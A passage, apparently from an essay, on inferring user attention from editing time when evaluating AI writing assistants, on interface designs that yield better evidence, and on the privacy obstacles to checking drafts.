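An assistant can also use the time a user takes as a sign of whether they were paying attention. Among the students who didn't have to give reasons, those who accepted all eight suggestions took a median of 53 seconds, compared with 120 for the others. A 300-word email takes 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so if the user sends it after five seconds, the assistant should ignore the empty edit. A long delay is much weaker evidence of attention, because the user may have been doing something else.

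Changing the interface might produce better evidence. An assistant could occasionally ask users for a short reason before they accept an important claim, as Tao and colleagues did, though users would soon tire of doing this for every email. *AnchoredAI* (2025) attached AI comments to the exact passages they concerned. Writers using it pasted in fewer words and made more selective changes than people using a chat window, and their revisions were about as good. So a company that changes its interface can't assume that a change in how much users edit comes from the model.

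Most of these remedies require personal data beyond the edits. A spot check may involve a stranger reading private correspondence, and tracking outcomes requires access to a document long after the user has finished with it. The landlord's email also contains the tenant's details, which the tenant may not have agreed to share. Privacy rules already make clinicians' edits hard to obtain. People who handle confidential documents are probably among the most likely to refuse to share them, so a company would have the fewest checks where a false draft could do the most harm.
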